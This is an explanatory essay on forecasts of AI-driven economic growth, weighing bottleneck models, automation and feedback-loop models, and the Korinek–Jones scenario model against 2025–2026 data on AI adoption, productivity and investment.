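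In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth depends heavily on when tasks are automated. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040, but forecasts at least 30 percent by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

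Even in a model designed around bottlenecks, annual U.S. growth can pass 7.6 percent before 2040. If growth climbed in a straight line from 2 percent in 2026 to 13 percent in 2040, it would average about 7.5 percent. In the model it climbs slowly at first and then faster, so the average would be lower.

AI also doesn't have to remove every bottleneck for output to triple. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which people must always do 5 percent of tasks. At $\sigma = 0.3$, making the other 95 percent free would raise output about 3.6-fold even if no workers moved to the remaining tasks, well above the factor of 1.93 that AI needs to supply. Growth would eventually slow to the pace at which people improve at those remaining tasks, but that could happen long after the economy had tripled. Over the next 15 years, those tasks are therefore a smaller obstacle than the many that machines will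 learn to do too late to help.

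## The view that growth will pass 7.6 percent and keep accelerating

If machines learned to do nearly all work soon enough, there would be no obvious reason for growth to settle at 5 percent, or at 7.6. The argument rests on standard growth theory, in which a shortage of workers slows growth. AI systems and robots that did people's jobs would end that shortage, because firms could manufacture them. Firms would invest output in more machines, which would produce more output.

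### Machines that make machines

The simplest model of such an economy has only one input:

$$Y = AK$$

$K$ is the stock of capital, including computers and robots, and $A$ is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. As Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain, $A$ is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save and invest a share $s$ of output, and a share $d$ of capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

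$$g = sA - d$$

In an ordinary economy $A$ falls as machines pile up. Here it stays the same, so growth doesn't fade.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) values the American capital stock at $70 trillion. American output is about $29 trillion a year, or about 0.4 units of output per unit of capital, though people now do much of the work. The table shows what growth would be at various values of $A$ if machines did all the work.

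| Output per unit of capital ($A$) | Saving 25%, wear 5% | Saving 40%, wear 5% | Saving 25%, wear 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 11% | −10% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 15% | −7.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 75% | 30% |

At ordinary saving rates, machines that were only as productive as today's mix of machines and people would therefore bring growth of about 5 percent a year, which is not explosive. Growth of 7.6 percent requires an $A$ of about 0.5 if capital lasts as long as buildings and roads, but about 1.1 if it becomes obsolete as quickly as computer chips. Growth of 30 percent requires 1.4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

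Growth in this model is fast but steady unless $A$ rises. Trammell and Korinek argue that $A$ would rise, because inventors would gain more from improving machines than from helping the few remaining workers. If $A$ started at 0.5 and rose by 5 percent a year, with saving of 25 percent and wear of 5 percent, growth would rise from 7.5 percent to about 15 percent after ten years and 28 percent after twenty.

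Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI system that does one person's work would cost about $15,000, based on a best guess of the computing done by a human brain and the price of computing in 2023. At that price, output would grow by 30 percent a year if people saved at least a fifth of it, a saving rate that many Western countries have reached. This growth would not require better technology, because the number of AI workers would grow so fast.

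The result depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. If one cost ten times as much, the same formula would give growth of about 6 percent, even before subtracting depreciation. For growth to reach 7.6 percent at a saving rate of a fifth, an AI worker could cost at most about $50,000 if equipment lost 5 percent of its value a year, or about $17,000 if it lost 20 percent. The calculation also leaves out the machinery needed for physical work, so a $15,000 system that can do an accountant's work still couldn't repair a roof.

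Consumption may also grow more slowly than the number of machines. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which robots build robots without human labor, while consumer goods still need both people and machines. If machines account for a third of the value of those goods, consumption grows a third as fast as the number of machines. The number of machines would then have to grow by about 23 percent a year for consumption to grow by 7.6 percent.

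### Why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up

Davidson argued in 2021 that the world had already been through a slow version of this process. For thousands of years, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, and growth there stopped accelerating soon afterwards. AI could restore the loop by taking the place of the extra people. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so more output.

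For growth to keep accelerating, rising output has to lead to more workers, whether people or machines that can do their work. Capital earns about a third of income, so doubling it multiplies output by about 1.26 ($2^{1/3}$). An estimate by Bloom and colleagues, which Erdil and Besiroglu use, implies that permanently doubling research spending eventually makes technology about 1.25 times as productive ($2^{0.32}$). Doubling both therefore multiplies output by only 1.57, which is too little to fund the next doubling. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output, and better technology would bring the total to 2.5. Output would then more than cover the next doubling, and growth would accelerate.

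The threshold in this calculation is a capital share of 0.68, because 0.68 and 0.32 add up to one. Raising the capital share from one-third to 0.68 would require machines to take over about half of the work that people do now.

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, had modeled the long acceleration by fitting a curve with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BCE (Roodman 2020). On that curve, the growth rate doubles whenever output rises about 3.5-fold. The median date for growth of 30 percent a year was 2043, and in the median case output became infinite in 2047. Roodman considered this implausible but informative. When he allowed for natural resources that can run down, output stayed finite, but an explosion could turn into a collapse. In a post for Open Philanthropy, he concluded that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable.

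The 2043 date was doubtful from the start. With data up to 2019, the model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was about 7 percent, when the world had been growing at about 3 percent. Starting the model at 3.5 percent instead moves the median date for 30 percent growth to around 2075, and starting it at 2 percent, a rich country's pace, moves it past 2110. The dates shift by decades because the model's high starting rate skips the early doublings of the growth rate, which take the longest. The curve also describes a feedback loop that stopped working in the 19th century. It may suggest how powerful the loop would be if restored, but it gives no basis for predicting when AI will restore it.

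Roodman (2026) has published a new version of the model, in which the median year for the explosion is still 2047. He now stresses that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. Most other work has shifted from ancient history to models of automation itself, which cover how much computing a task requires, who pays for it and how much faster research becomes. One of these models, which Davidson wrote with three economists, has superseded his 2021 report.

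### What models of automation predict

Korinek and Suh ranked tasks by how much computing they require. As computing becomes more plentiful, machines take over more complex tasks. In their business-as-usual scenario, there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, so people always keep some. In the other two scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years or after five. Cunningham reports that automation within 20 years raises growth about tenfold, to 18 percent a year. This implies a starting rate of about 1.8 percent, which is typical of a rich country rather than the world. For the five-year scenario, he reports that output doubles every four years, or grows about 19 percent a year. That is barely faster than in the 20-year scenario, so the two figures may describe different stages of the transition.

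Wages in the 20-year scenario eventually fall by about 85 percent. They rise first, while people are still scarce in the tasks that machines can't do, and collapse once machines can do those tasks too. Everyone in the model still has a job, but at a wage set by the cost of a machine.

*GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes the investment that pays for AI. Spending on chips and research increases the supply of effective computing, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective computing lets AI do more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. The model also includes the cost of expanding quickly and some physical limits, such as energy.

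In the model that Potlogea and Ho (2025) present in *AI and explosive growth redux*, world growth at the default settings can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of all tasks. Growth reaches 30 percent when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks, so at 40 percent of tasks it should be between 20 and 30 percent. Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers keep only part of the benefits of their research, investors don't know how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers never find other jobs. With all three, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and presumably lower at 30 percent of tasks. It still becomes explosive around full automation.

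Both versions pass 7.6 percent while people still do most of the work, which seems to contradict the argument about weak links. Part of the explanation is that GATE by default assumes tasks are easier to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti do, with an elasticity of about 0.6 instead of 0.3. In the simplified economy from the discussion of bottlenecks, making 30 percent of tasks free would multiply output by about 2.5 with an elasticity of 0.6 and by about 1.7 with 0.3. Potlogea and Ho report that much stronger bottlenecks usually do not prevent a large acceleration, but GATE also lets the number of AI workers grow extremely quickly.

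That growth depends on a planner who invests on behalf of the whole world and, by default, can see the future. According to GATE, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Adding the first two brakes lowered the figure only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap between the model's figure and actual investment. The world may be investing too little, they say, or investors may see something important that the model leaves out.

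They also doubt GATE's growth figures. Its default forecast for 2027 is 23 percent, which they called "extremely unlikely" when they published it in June 2025. The OECD now expects 3.3 percent for that year. GATE leaves out the slow spread of technology between firms and the need for robots to do physical work, both of which would lower growth. It also leaves out productivity gains from anything other than AI, which would raise growth. They recommend using the model for general lessons rather than precise forecasts, and conclude that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain.

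Erdil and Besiroglu had reached a similar position in 2023. They saw about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. By their account, Davidson had put the chance at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Neither figure is the probability that the world will triple its output in the next 15 years, and someone could accept even odds by 2100 while still expecting ordinary growth through the 2030s.

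### When automated research takes off and when it fades

AI wouldn't need to replace most workers if it could speed up its own improvement. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the pace of research, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. Whether improvement speeds up depends on how many doublings of efficiency each doubling of total research effort yields.

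If the answer is two and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about eight and a half months and the one after that takes six. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into three and a half years. If the answer is one half, the second doubling takes two years, the third four and the fourth eight, so progress keeps slowing. If the answer is exactly one, every doubling takes a year. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the first case means very rapid progress until some limit stops it.

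Estimates of this number differ greatly between fields. Trammell and Korinek collect several:

| Field | Doublings per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Whole economy, Bloom and colleagues | about 1/3 |
| Whole economy, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability | about 3/5 |
| AI software | above 1 |
| Computer chips | about 5 |

Automating research throughout the economy would therefore not cause explosive growth by itself, as long as production still needed people. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, in the long run, technology would advance half as fast as the population grows instead of a third as fast. If the population grew 1 percent a year, technology would advance 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

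Much more could happen in the years before that long run. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. A temporary surge in research might then automate production too, which would make the faster growth permanent.

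Chips and software are much more promising than the economy as a whole, although the figure for chips may include progress that came from other industries. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such fields in one model. In this model, better chips speed up software research, better software speeds up research everywhere, and higher output funds more research of every kind. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

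The threshold is low if returns to research match those of the past. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI would need to take over only 13 percent of tasks if it took over the same share in every sector, about a quarter of what the calculation with a single research sector required. Automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in ordinary production. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

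These figures assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly one. At that value no task can become a bottleneck, because enough of one always makes up for a shortage of another. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks are an important part of the economics of AI and would make AI-driven growth trail off. Growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks quickly enough to stay ahead of the bottlenecks. They also point out that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to explode. The 13 percent figure is therefore best read as an indication of how powerful the loops are, rather than as a sign that explosive growth is near.

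Bottlenecks can also occur in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, from greater capability, which lets them do a larger share of the tasks. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, automating half of them can only double total output, just as in production. Further gains have to come from automating the rest. But progress also stalls if capability grows without efficiency, because the same computing power has to be spread over more tasks. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must yield more than one doubling of both efficiency and capability.

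In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions whether a huge number of researchers could work effectively at the same time. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. A second factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team adds nothing if it writes the same paper as the first. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others.

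AI teams have some advantages here, since a new copy of an AI researcher needs no training and can read every colleague's notes. But the copies share the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. How far research accelerates depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If they keep up with the number of researchers, the explosion happens as in the simpler models. If they improve more slowly, it may come later, or growth may settle at a higher rate. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has measured this, and proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

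Two things outside the laboratory could also slow growth. Firms invest in research because a new product earns profits until a better one replaces it, and if replacements come every few weeks, the investment may no longer be profitable. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason. Research may also depend on what people and firms learn by making and using things. A million virtual engineers can design an aircraft quickly, but they still need to find out how it behaves after 10,000 flights.

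### What AI insiders expect

Some current and former AI developers expect growth well above 7.6 percent a year. Amodei's figure is 10 to 15 percent. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that growth of 30 percent or more was possible within a decade, which means by 2034.

If only the advanced economies grew at the rates in Amodei's range, and developing ones kept their present pace, the world economy would grow by about 7.6 to 10.5 percent a year at market exchange rates, or 6.4 to 8.1 percent with PPP weights. The lower end of the PPP range is below 7.6 percent. World growth of 30 percent would require a boom nearly everywhere.

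Not everyone who builds the models shares these expectations. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying that he did not personally predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years, although the model produces it with some reasonable settings. Erdil expected such growth to take longer and allowed that the model might be wrong. Anton Korinek, who helped write several of the studies behind this view, now heads a research team on the economics of advanced AI at the Anthropic Institute. He did the work on feedback loops before he joined.

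### Regulation, resources and untested equations

Governments could stop explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu take this possibility seriously, but they think it would require lasting global cooperation, because any country that held back would give up a great deal of income and because training a given AI system keeps getting cheaper. This is a good reason to doubt a permanent halt, but a weaker reason to doubt that ordinary rules, such as building permits, medical licences and safety tests, would slow growth. Such rules need no treaty, and they apply most directly to the physical work that explosive growth would have to include. If countries with half of world output kept growing by 3 percent a year, the rest would have to grow by 12.2 percent for the world to reach 7.6 percent.

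Natural resources are a less immediate limit than they may appear. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight, according to Trammell and Korinek, and owners of natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income. If energy use grew by 7.6 percent a year, it would take well over a century to match all that sunlight, compared with little more than 30 years at 30 percent a year. Explosive growth would therefore have to end within a few decades, but there is room for growth to triple.

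Resources can slow growth long before they run out. In a version of the model with a fixed amount of land, long-run growth is TFP growth divided by the share of income that goes to land:

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{\text{land's share}}$$

The World Bank estimates TFP growth of 0.8 percent a year for this decade. At that rate, if machines did all the work, output would grow by 16 percent a year with a land share of 5 percent, and by 7.6 percent with a share of 10.5 percent. Land here means anything that machines can't make more of. The formula also assumes that land's share stays constant. If land were hard to replace, its share would rise as machines multiplied, and growth would slow.

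O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, warn that explosive growth could be catastrophic because economic activity has proved hard to separate from environmental damage. AI could make factories more efficient, but they expect the increase in production to outweigh the savings. This is mainly an argument that explosive growth would be bad. The damage would limit growth only if it reduced output or led governments to intervene.

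A harder problem is that nobody has tested these models under the conditions they describe. Economists estimated the returns to research using data on human researchers, in economies where capital earned about a third of income, but the models apply those estimates to an economy with hardly any human work. Erdil and Besiroglu give this as a reason not to trust their own odds too much. The Foundation for American Innovation called both their review and Davidson's report useful thought experiments with limited methods. The same objection applies to anyone who assumes the last century's steady growth will continue in a world where machines can do most jobs.

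Experts who made long-range forecasts before the AI boom may not have considered such a world. Davidson describes a survey in which every expert gave at least a 90 percent chance that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. The survey showed them 20th-century growth rates and did not mention AI. O'Neill and colleagues attribute much of the gap between high and low forecasts to whether the forecaster expects AGI.

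### How long growth would stay near 7.6 percent

If growth keeps accelerating, it will pass 7.6 percent rather than settle there. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the steady growth rate, and automating 13 percent leaves no steady rate. If the world economy behaved this way, automation would have to stop between 8 and 13 percent of tasks for growth to settle at 7.6 percent, two and a half times the present rate. At GATE's default settings, growth rises from 5 to 10 percent within about two years.

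Growth could also accelerate slowly. In Roodman's historical model, output has to grow 3.5-fold before its growth rate doubles. At that pace, going from 5 to 10 percent growth a year would take about 18 years.

The table shows three paths on which growth starts at 3 percent in the first year and doubles at regular intervals.

| Growth doubles every | Year in which it reaches 7.6% | Years spent between 5% and 10% | Growth in year 15 | Output after 15 years |
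|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5 | 3 | 76% | 20 |
| 6 years | 9 | 6 | 15% | 3.0 |
| 10 years | 15 | 10 | 7.9% | 2.1 |

Output triples in 15 years only if the growth rate doubles about every six years or faster. On the slowest path, growth reaches 7.6 percent in the fifteenth year, but output has only about doubled by then and doesn't triple until the nineteenth. On the middle path, growth is still below 5 percent in the fifth year, about the pace expected under the bottleneck view. Growth reaches 7.6 percent four years later and is twice that by the time output has tripled.

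## What would have to be true for growth to reach 7.6 percent

Forecasts of AI and growth are hard to compare because most come from different models. Forecasters who predict 2 percent and 20 percent growth may disagree about what AI can do, how quickly firms will adopt it or how economies work, and the numbers don't show which. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) represents the main expectations in one model of the American economy up to the start of 2030. Growth stays below 7.6 percent in the middle scenario and is more than twice as fast in the extreme one, so inputs between those two scenarios give a rough idea of what 7.6 percent would require.

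### One model, three scenarios

The model has four main inputs:

1. Tasks affected: the share of human work, weighted by pay, that AI can help with or do.
2. Diffusion: how much of that work people actually use AI for.
3. Gain per task: how much AI lowers the cost of the work.
4. Share automated: how much of the AI-assisted work AI does by itself, rather than alongside a person.

AI can affect only knowledge work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of all human work done with AI.

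| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All human work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving where AI is used | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share automated | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to January 2030, as published | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
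| The same growth as an ordinary percentage | – | 2.4% | 5.5% | 16.6% |
| Unemployment | – | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The table has two rows for growth because Korinek and colleagues report it as a change in logarithms, which makes fast growth look slower. Without AI, the model economy would grow 2 percent a year.

Most of the gain in output comes from extra capital. In the substantial scenario, TFP is only 3.1 percent higher than it would be without AI, but GDP is 8.3 percent higher. When AI takes over a task, firms buy more machines to do it, and the worker eventually does something else. The capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger, which accounts for most of the difference between the TFP and GDP gains. The share of tasks automated therefore matters for growth even though it has no direct effect on TFP.

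The model gives growth of about 7.6 percent in the final year if every input is set a fifth of the way from the substantial scenario to the extreme one and the equations are solved without unemployment. AI could then affect 34 percent of human work, and people would use it for 44 percent of that, or about 15 percent of all human work. Where they used it, AI would cut the cost of the work by about 40 percent, mostly by doing it alone. By the model's estimate, the share of human work involving AI was 1.4 percent in mid-2026, so it would have to rise about tenfold in three and a half years.

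Even that would be a single year of fast growth in one country. The extreme scenario averages only 6.9 percent a year from the start of 2024 to the start of 2030, because almost all of AI's effect comes after 2027. The economy would keep growing at 7.6 percent only if AI kept taking over new work or doing its existing work ever more cheaply. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots, which would matter increasingly after that.

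### What the model leaves out

Faster research hardly matters in this model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. This is because research spending follows a fixed path as a share of GDP. If AI makes the economy a third richer, the research budget also grows by a third, but the extra discoveries take decades to accumulate.

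The model also has no feedback loop in which research improves AI and better AI speeds up research, so any self-improvement has to be included in the assumed gain per task. Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound, and acknowledge that the model can't produce the explosive growth that Korinek found in his work with Davidson. With such a loop, growth could be faster than in the extreme scenario.

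Other omissions could lower growth. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, lists policy responses, business cycles, financial disruption and catastrophes among the things the model omits. Policy could matter a great deal in the extreme scenario, where nearly 18 percent of knowledge workers would be unemployed. Workers' total income would be almost the same as without AI, so practically the whole gain in GDP would go to owners of capital. Governments would very likely respond. They might pay compensation, which need not slow growth much, or restrict the automation itself.

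The Anthropic Institute, which published the model, belongs to Anthropic, a company that sells AI and has an interest in people expecting it to be important. The 14 percent starting figure for tasks affected also comes from data on the use of Anthropic's own model, Claude. However, the equations and inputs are public, and anyone can change them. Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft but were not asked to endorse it. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data, and more than one said the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

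Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but in August 2026 they surveyed 10,980 American adults about the model's inputs and ran the complete answers through it. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and a quarter of respondents gave answers implying about 10 percent or more. The respondents weren't forecasting GDP, and someone who expects AI to halve the time a task takes may never have considered what that implies for the whole economy.

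### How much people use AI now

The simplest measure of diffusion is the share of firms that use AI, and estimates for the United States range from a quarter to more than half. The Census Bureau surveys a large national sample of businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports the Bureau's results, in which the share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The latest figure, for the two weeks to November 1, is 25 percent.

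That last figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier ones. The Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" in October because an executive order had told federal agencies to use the term (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). An earlier change matters more for anyone reading old charts. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services, and it now covers any business function. The new wording accounts for part of the apparent jump around that date.

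Large firms are much more likely to use AI. By October, about 41 percent of those with at least 250 employees did, according to Willison's analysis. Use also varied by industry in the spring, at about 40 percent in the information sector but only 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Because the firms using AI tend to be larger, they account for a greater share of workers than of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that the 18 percent of firms using AI last winter employed 32 percent of workers.

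Two higher figures come from different samples. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but the figure apparently comes from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses and whose customers may not be typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. But the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

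Hours of AI use are a better measure than counts of firms that use it, because a firm counts as a user whether AI does half its work or drafts one email. The best American figures on hours come from a quarterly survey of workers by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

| Share of American workers or work hours | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | 40.5% |
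| Work hours spent using it | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Work hours saved | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The August figures are from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the spring figures for hours. One lower reading may be noise or a result of summer holidays. Other surveys also give different levels of use. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026) cites Census data in which about 55 percent of workers use AI on the job. But the quarterly survey does not yet show use taking off.

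AI use is also widespread but limited. In Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick and his co-authors report that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. The most common use is reading documents to gather technical information, and 61 percent of the people who perform that task use AI for it. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, so use should spread to more tasks as people gain experience. Some gaps may last longer. Medical secretaries use AI far less than their tasks would predict, probably because they handle private records and mistakes can have serious consequences.

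These data support one of the model's starting values and cast doubt on another. In August workers spent 5.3 percent of their hours using AI and saved another 2.1 percent, so the work they did with AI would otherwise have taken 7.4 percent of all hours. AI cut the time needed for that work by about 28 percent, which is in line with the model. But the model assumes that 1.4 percent of work is done with AI, and 7.4 percent is about five times that. Workers may exaggerate, and an hour spent using AI may include a good deal of ordinary work. The model's figure is also deliberately low, since it is based partly on data from late 2025 and counts assistance at half weight.

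If workers' reports are right, AI would have to double its share of work by 2030, rather than increase it tenfold, to reach 15 percent. That would leave less to add to growth in the next few years, because more of the gain would already be part of today's GDP. Growth depends on how fast the time savings rise, and they have risen slowly. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), they went from 1.4 percent of work hours at the end of 2024 to 2.2 percent in the spring of 2026, or about half a percentage point a year.

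### Productivity and investment for the whole world

The growth formula shows what steady growth of 7.6 percent would require of the world economy. Suppose that capital earns 40 percent of income, as in the American model, and that the workforce grows as fast as the population, by 0.9 percent a year. In steady growth, capital grows at the same rate as output, so the formula reduces to

$$g_A = (1-\alpha)(g_Y - g_L) = 0.6 \times (7.6 - 0.9) \approx 4.0$$

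Total factor productivity (TFP) would have to grow by about 4 percent a year, or 4.5 percent with the more usual capital share of one-third. The World Bank expects TFP growth of 0.8 percent a year this decade without a major technological shift. Even the 2.7 percent TFP growth in its most optimistic AI scenario would raise output by only about 5.4 percent a year, if investment kept up.

For growth to reach 4 percent, AI would have to add 3.2 percentage points a year to the expected 0.8 percent. That is three to four times the 0.9 points that the World Bank says electrification may have added in Europe.

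To lift growth from 3 to 7.6 percent with the same capital share, AI would have to save a further 4.6 percent of labour costs worldwide every year. At that rate, work that would have taken 100 hours without AI would take 52 after 15 years. The savings American workers report have been rising by about half a point a year, so the pace would have to be about nine times as fast. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over three years, which is also about half a point a year.

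Automation is another way to meet the requirement, because less TFP growth is needed as capital's share rises. At a capital share of 55 percent, the level in the extreme scenario, TFP would have to grow by 3 percent a year. At 88 percent, the expected 0.8 percent would be enough. The explosive view depends on something like this second case, in which machines do nearly everything and ordinary technical progress is enough.

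Capital can grow by 7.6 percent a year only if people invest enough. With a capital stock of 3.5 times annual output, of which 5 percent wears out each year, the investment share has to be

$$\frac{I}{Y} = (g_Y + d)\,\frac{K}{Y} = (0.076 + 0.05) \times 3.5 \approx 0.44$$

The table gives the same calculation at other growth rates.

| Steady world growth | TFP growth needed | Investment needed, share of output |
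|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3% | 28% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 35% |
| 7.6% | 4.0% | 44% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 53% |

Investing 44 percent of output is possible for a country, and China has invested more than 40 percent for most of the past two decades. It would be much harder for the whole world, because even if owners of capital reinvested all their profit, rent and interest, wage earners would still have to supply the rest. People who expect to be three times as rich in 15 years also have less reason to save, so interest rates would probably have to rise a lot before they saved that much. If chips and other short-lived equipment raised average depreciation from 5 to 7 percent a year, the world would have to invest 51 percent of its output.

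The American model's extreme scenario does not account for this difficulty. Its capital stock grows so fast that investment would have to average more than 70 percent of GDP from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, compared with about 25 percent without AI. Korinek and colleagues say they assume more capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide, partly because the world market can finance data centres and firms can build them in a year or two. Unlike the United States, the world as a whole can't borrow from abroad. When Korinek and colleagues make capital harder to obtain, the extreme scenario's gain in GDP shrinks from 32 to 21 percent.

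A shortage of investment would slow growth without stopping it. If TFP grew by 4 percent a year but investment stayed at 28 percent of output, world output after 15 years would be about two and a half times today's level instead of three times, an average growth rate of 6.3 percent a year. For output to triple at that rate of investment, TFP would have to grow by almost 5 percent a year. Productivity growth is therefore the more important of the two requirements, and if it is too slow, high investment can't make up for it.

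### Which countries would have to grow

The United States produces about 26 percent of world output at market exchange rates. The next table shows how fast the rest of the world would have to grow for world growth to average 7.6 percent.

| American growth | Growth needed elsewhere in the first year | Growth needed elsewhere to triple world output in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (modest scenario) | 9.4% | 8.8% |
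| 5.5% (substantial) | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| 16.6% (extreme) | 4.4% | none |

If the United States grew only as fast as in the substantial scenario, other countries would have to grow faster than it did. With the extreme scenario's growth rate, they would need only 4.4 percent in the first year, compared with a little over 3 percent now. (Taking the published 15.4 percent as an ordinary growth rate gives 4.9 percent.)

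The last entry is surprising, but an economy that grows by 16.6 percent a year for 15 years becomes ten times as large. American output alone would then be 2.6 times what the whole world produces now, and world output would more than triple even if no other country grew. This would require the United States to sustain for 15 years the growth rate that the extreme scenario reaches in its final year. With PPP weights, which put the American share closer to 15 percent, the rest of the world would still have to grow by almost 4 percent a year for world output to triple.

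Without explosive growth in the United States, poorer countries would have to supply most of the increase. If every advanced economy matched the substantial scenario's 5.5 percent, developing economies would have to grow by about 10.4 percent a year, more than twice as fast as now, for world growth to reach 7.6 percent.

The evidence on whether emerging and developing economies are ready for AI is mostly discouraging. The World Bank reports that they had less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity as of mid-2025, and that low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent. Only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022. Many AI systems also work best in English and need adapting to local languages and conditions. The few studies of productivity in developing countries generally find that AI will help much less there than in rich countries.

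But countries vary widely around these averages. Middle-income countries already account for 40 percent of the use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and low-income ones for less than 1 percent. The poorest countries produce so little that their lack of internet access, however harmful to their people, barely affects world output. China, India and other large middle-income economies matter far more. A country can also use AI without its own data centres. Customer-service staff in the Philippines became 15 percent more productive with an AI assistant, and the World Bank suggests that simple chat apps could help small farmers identify crop diseases.

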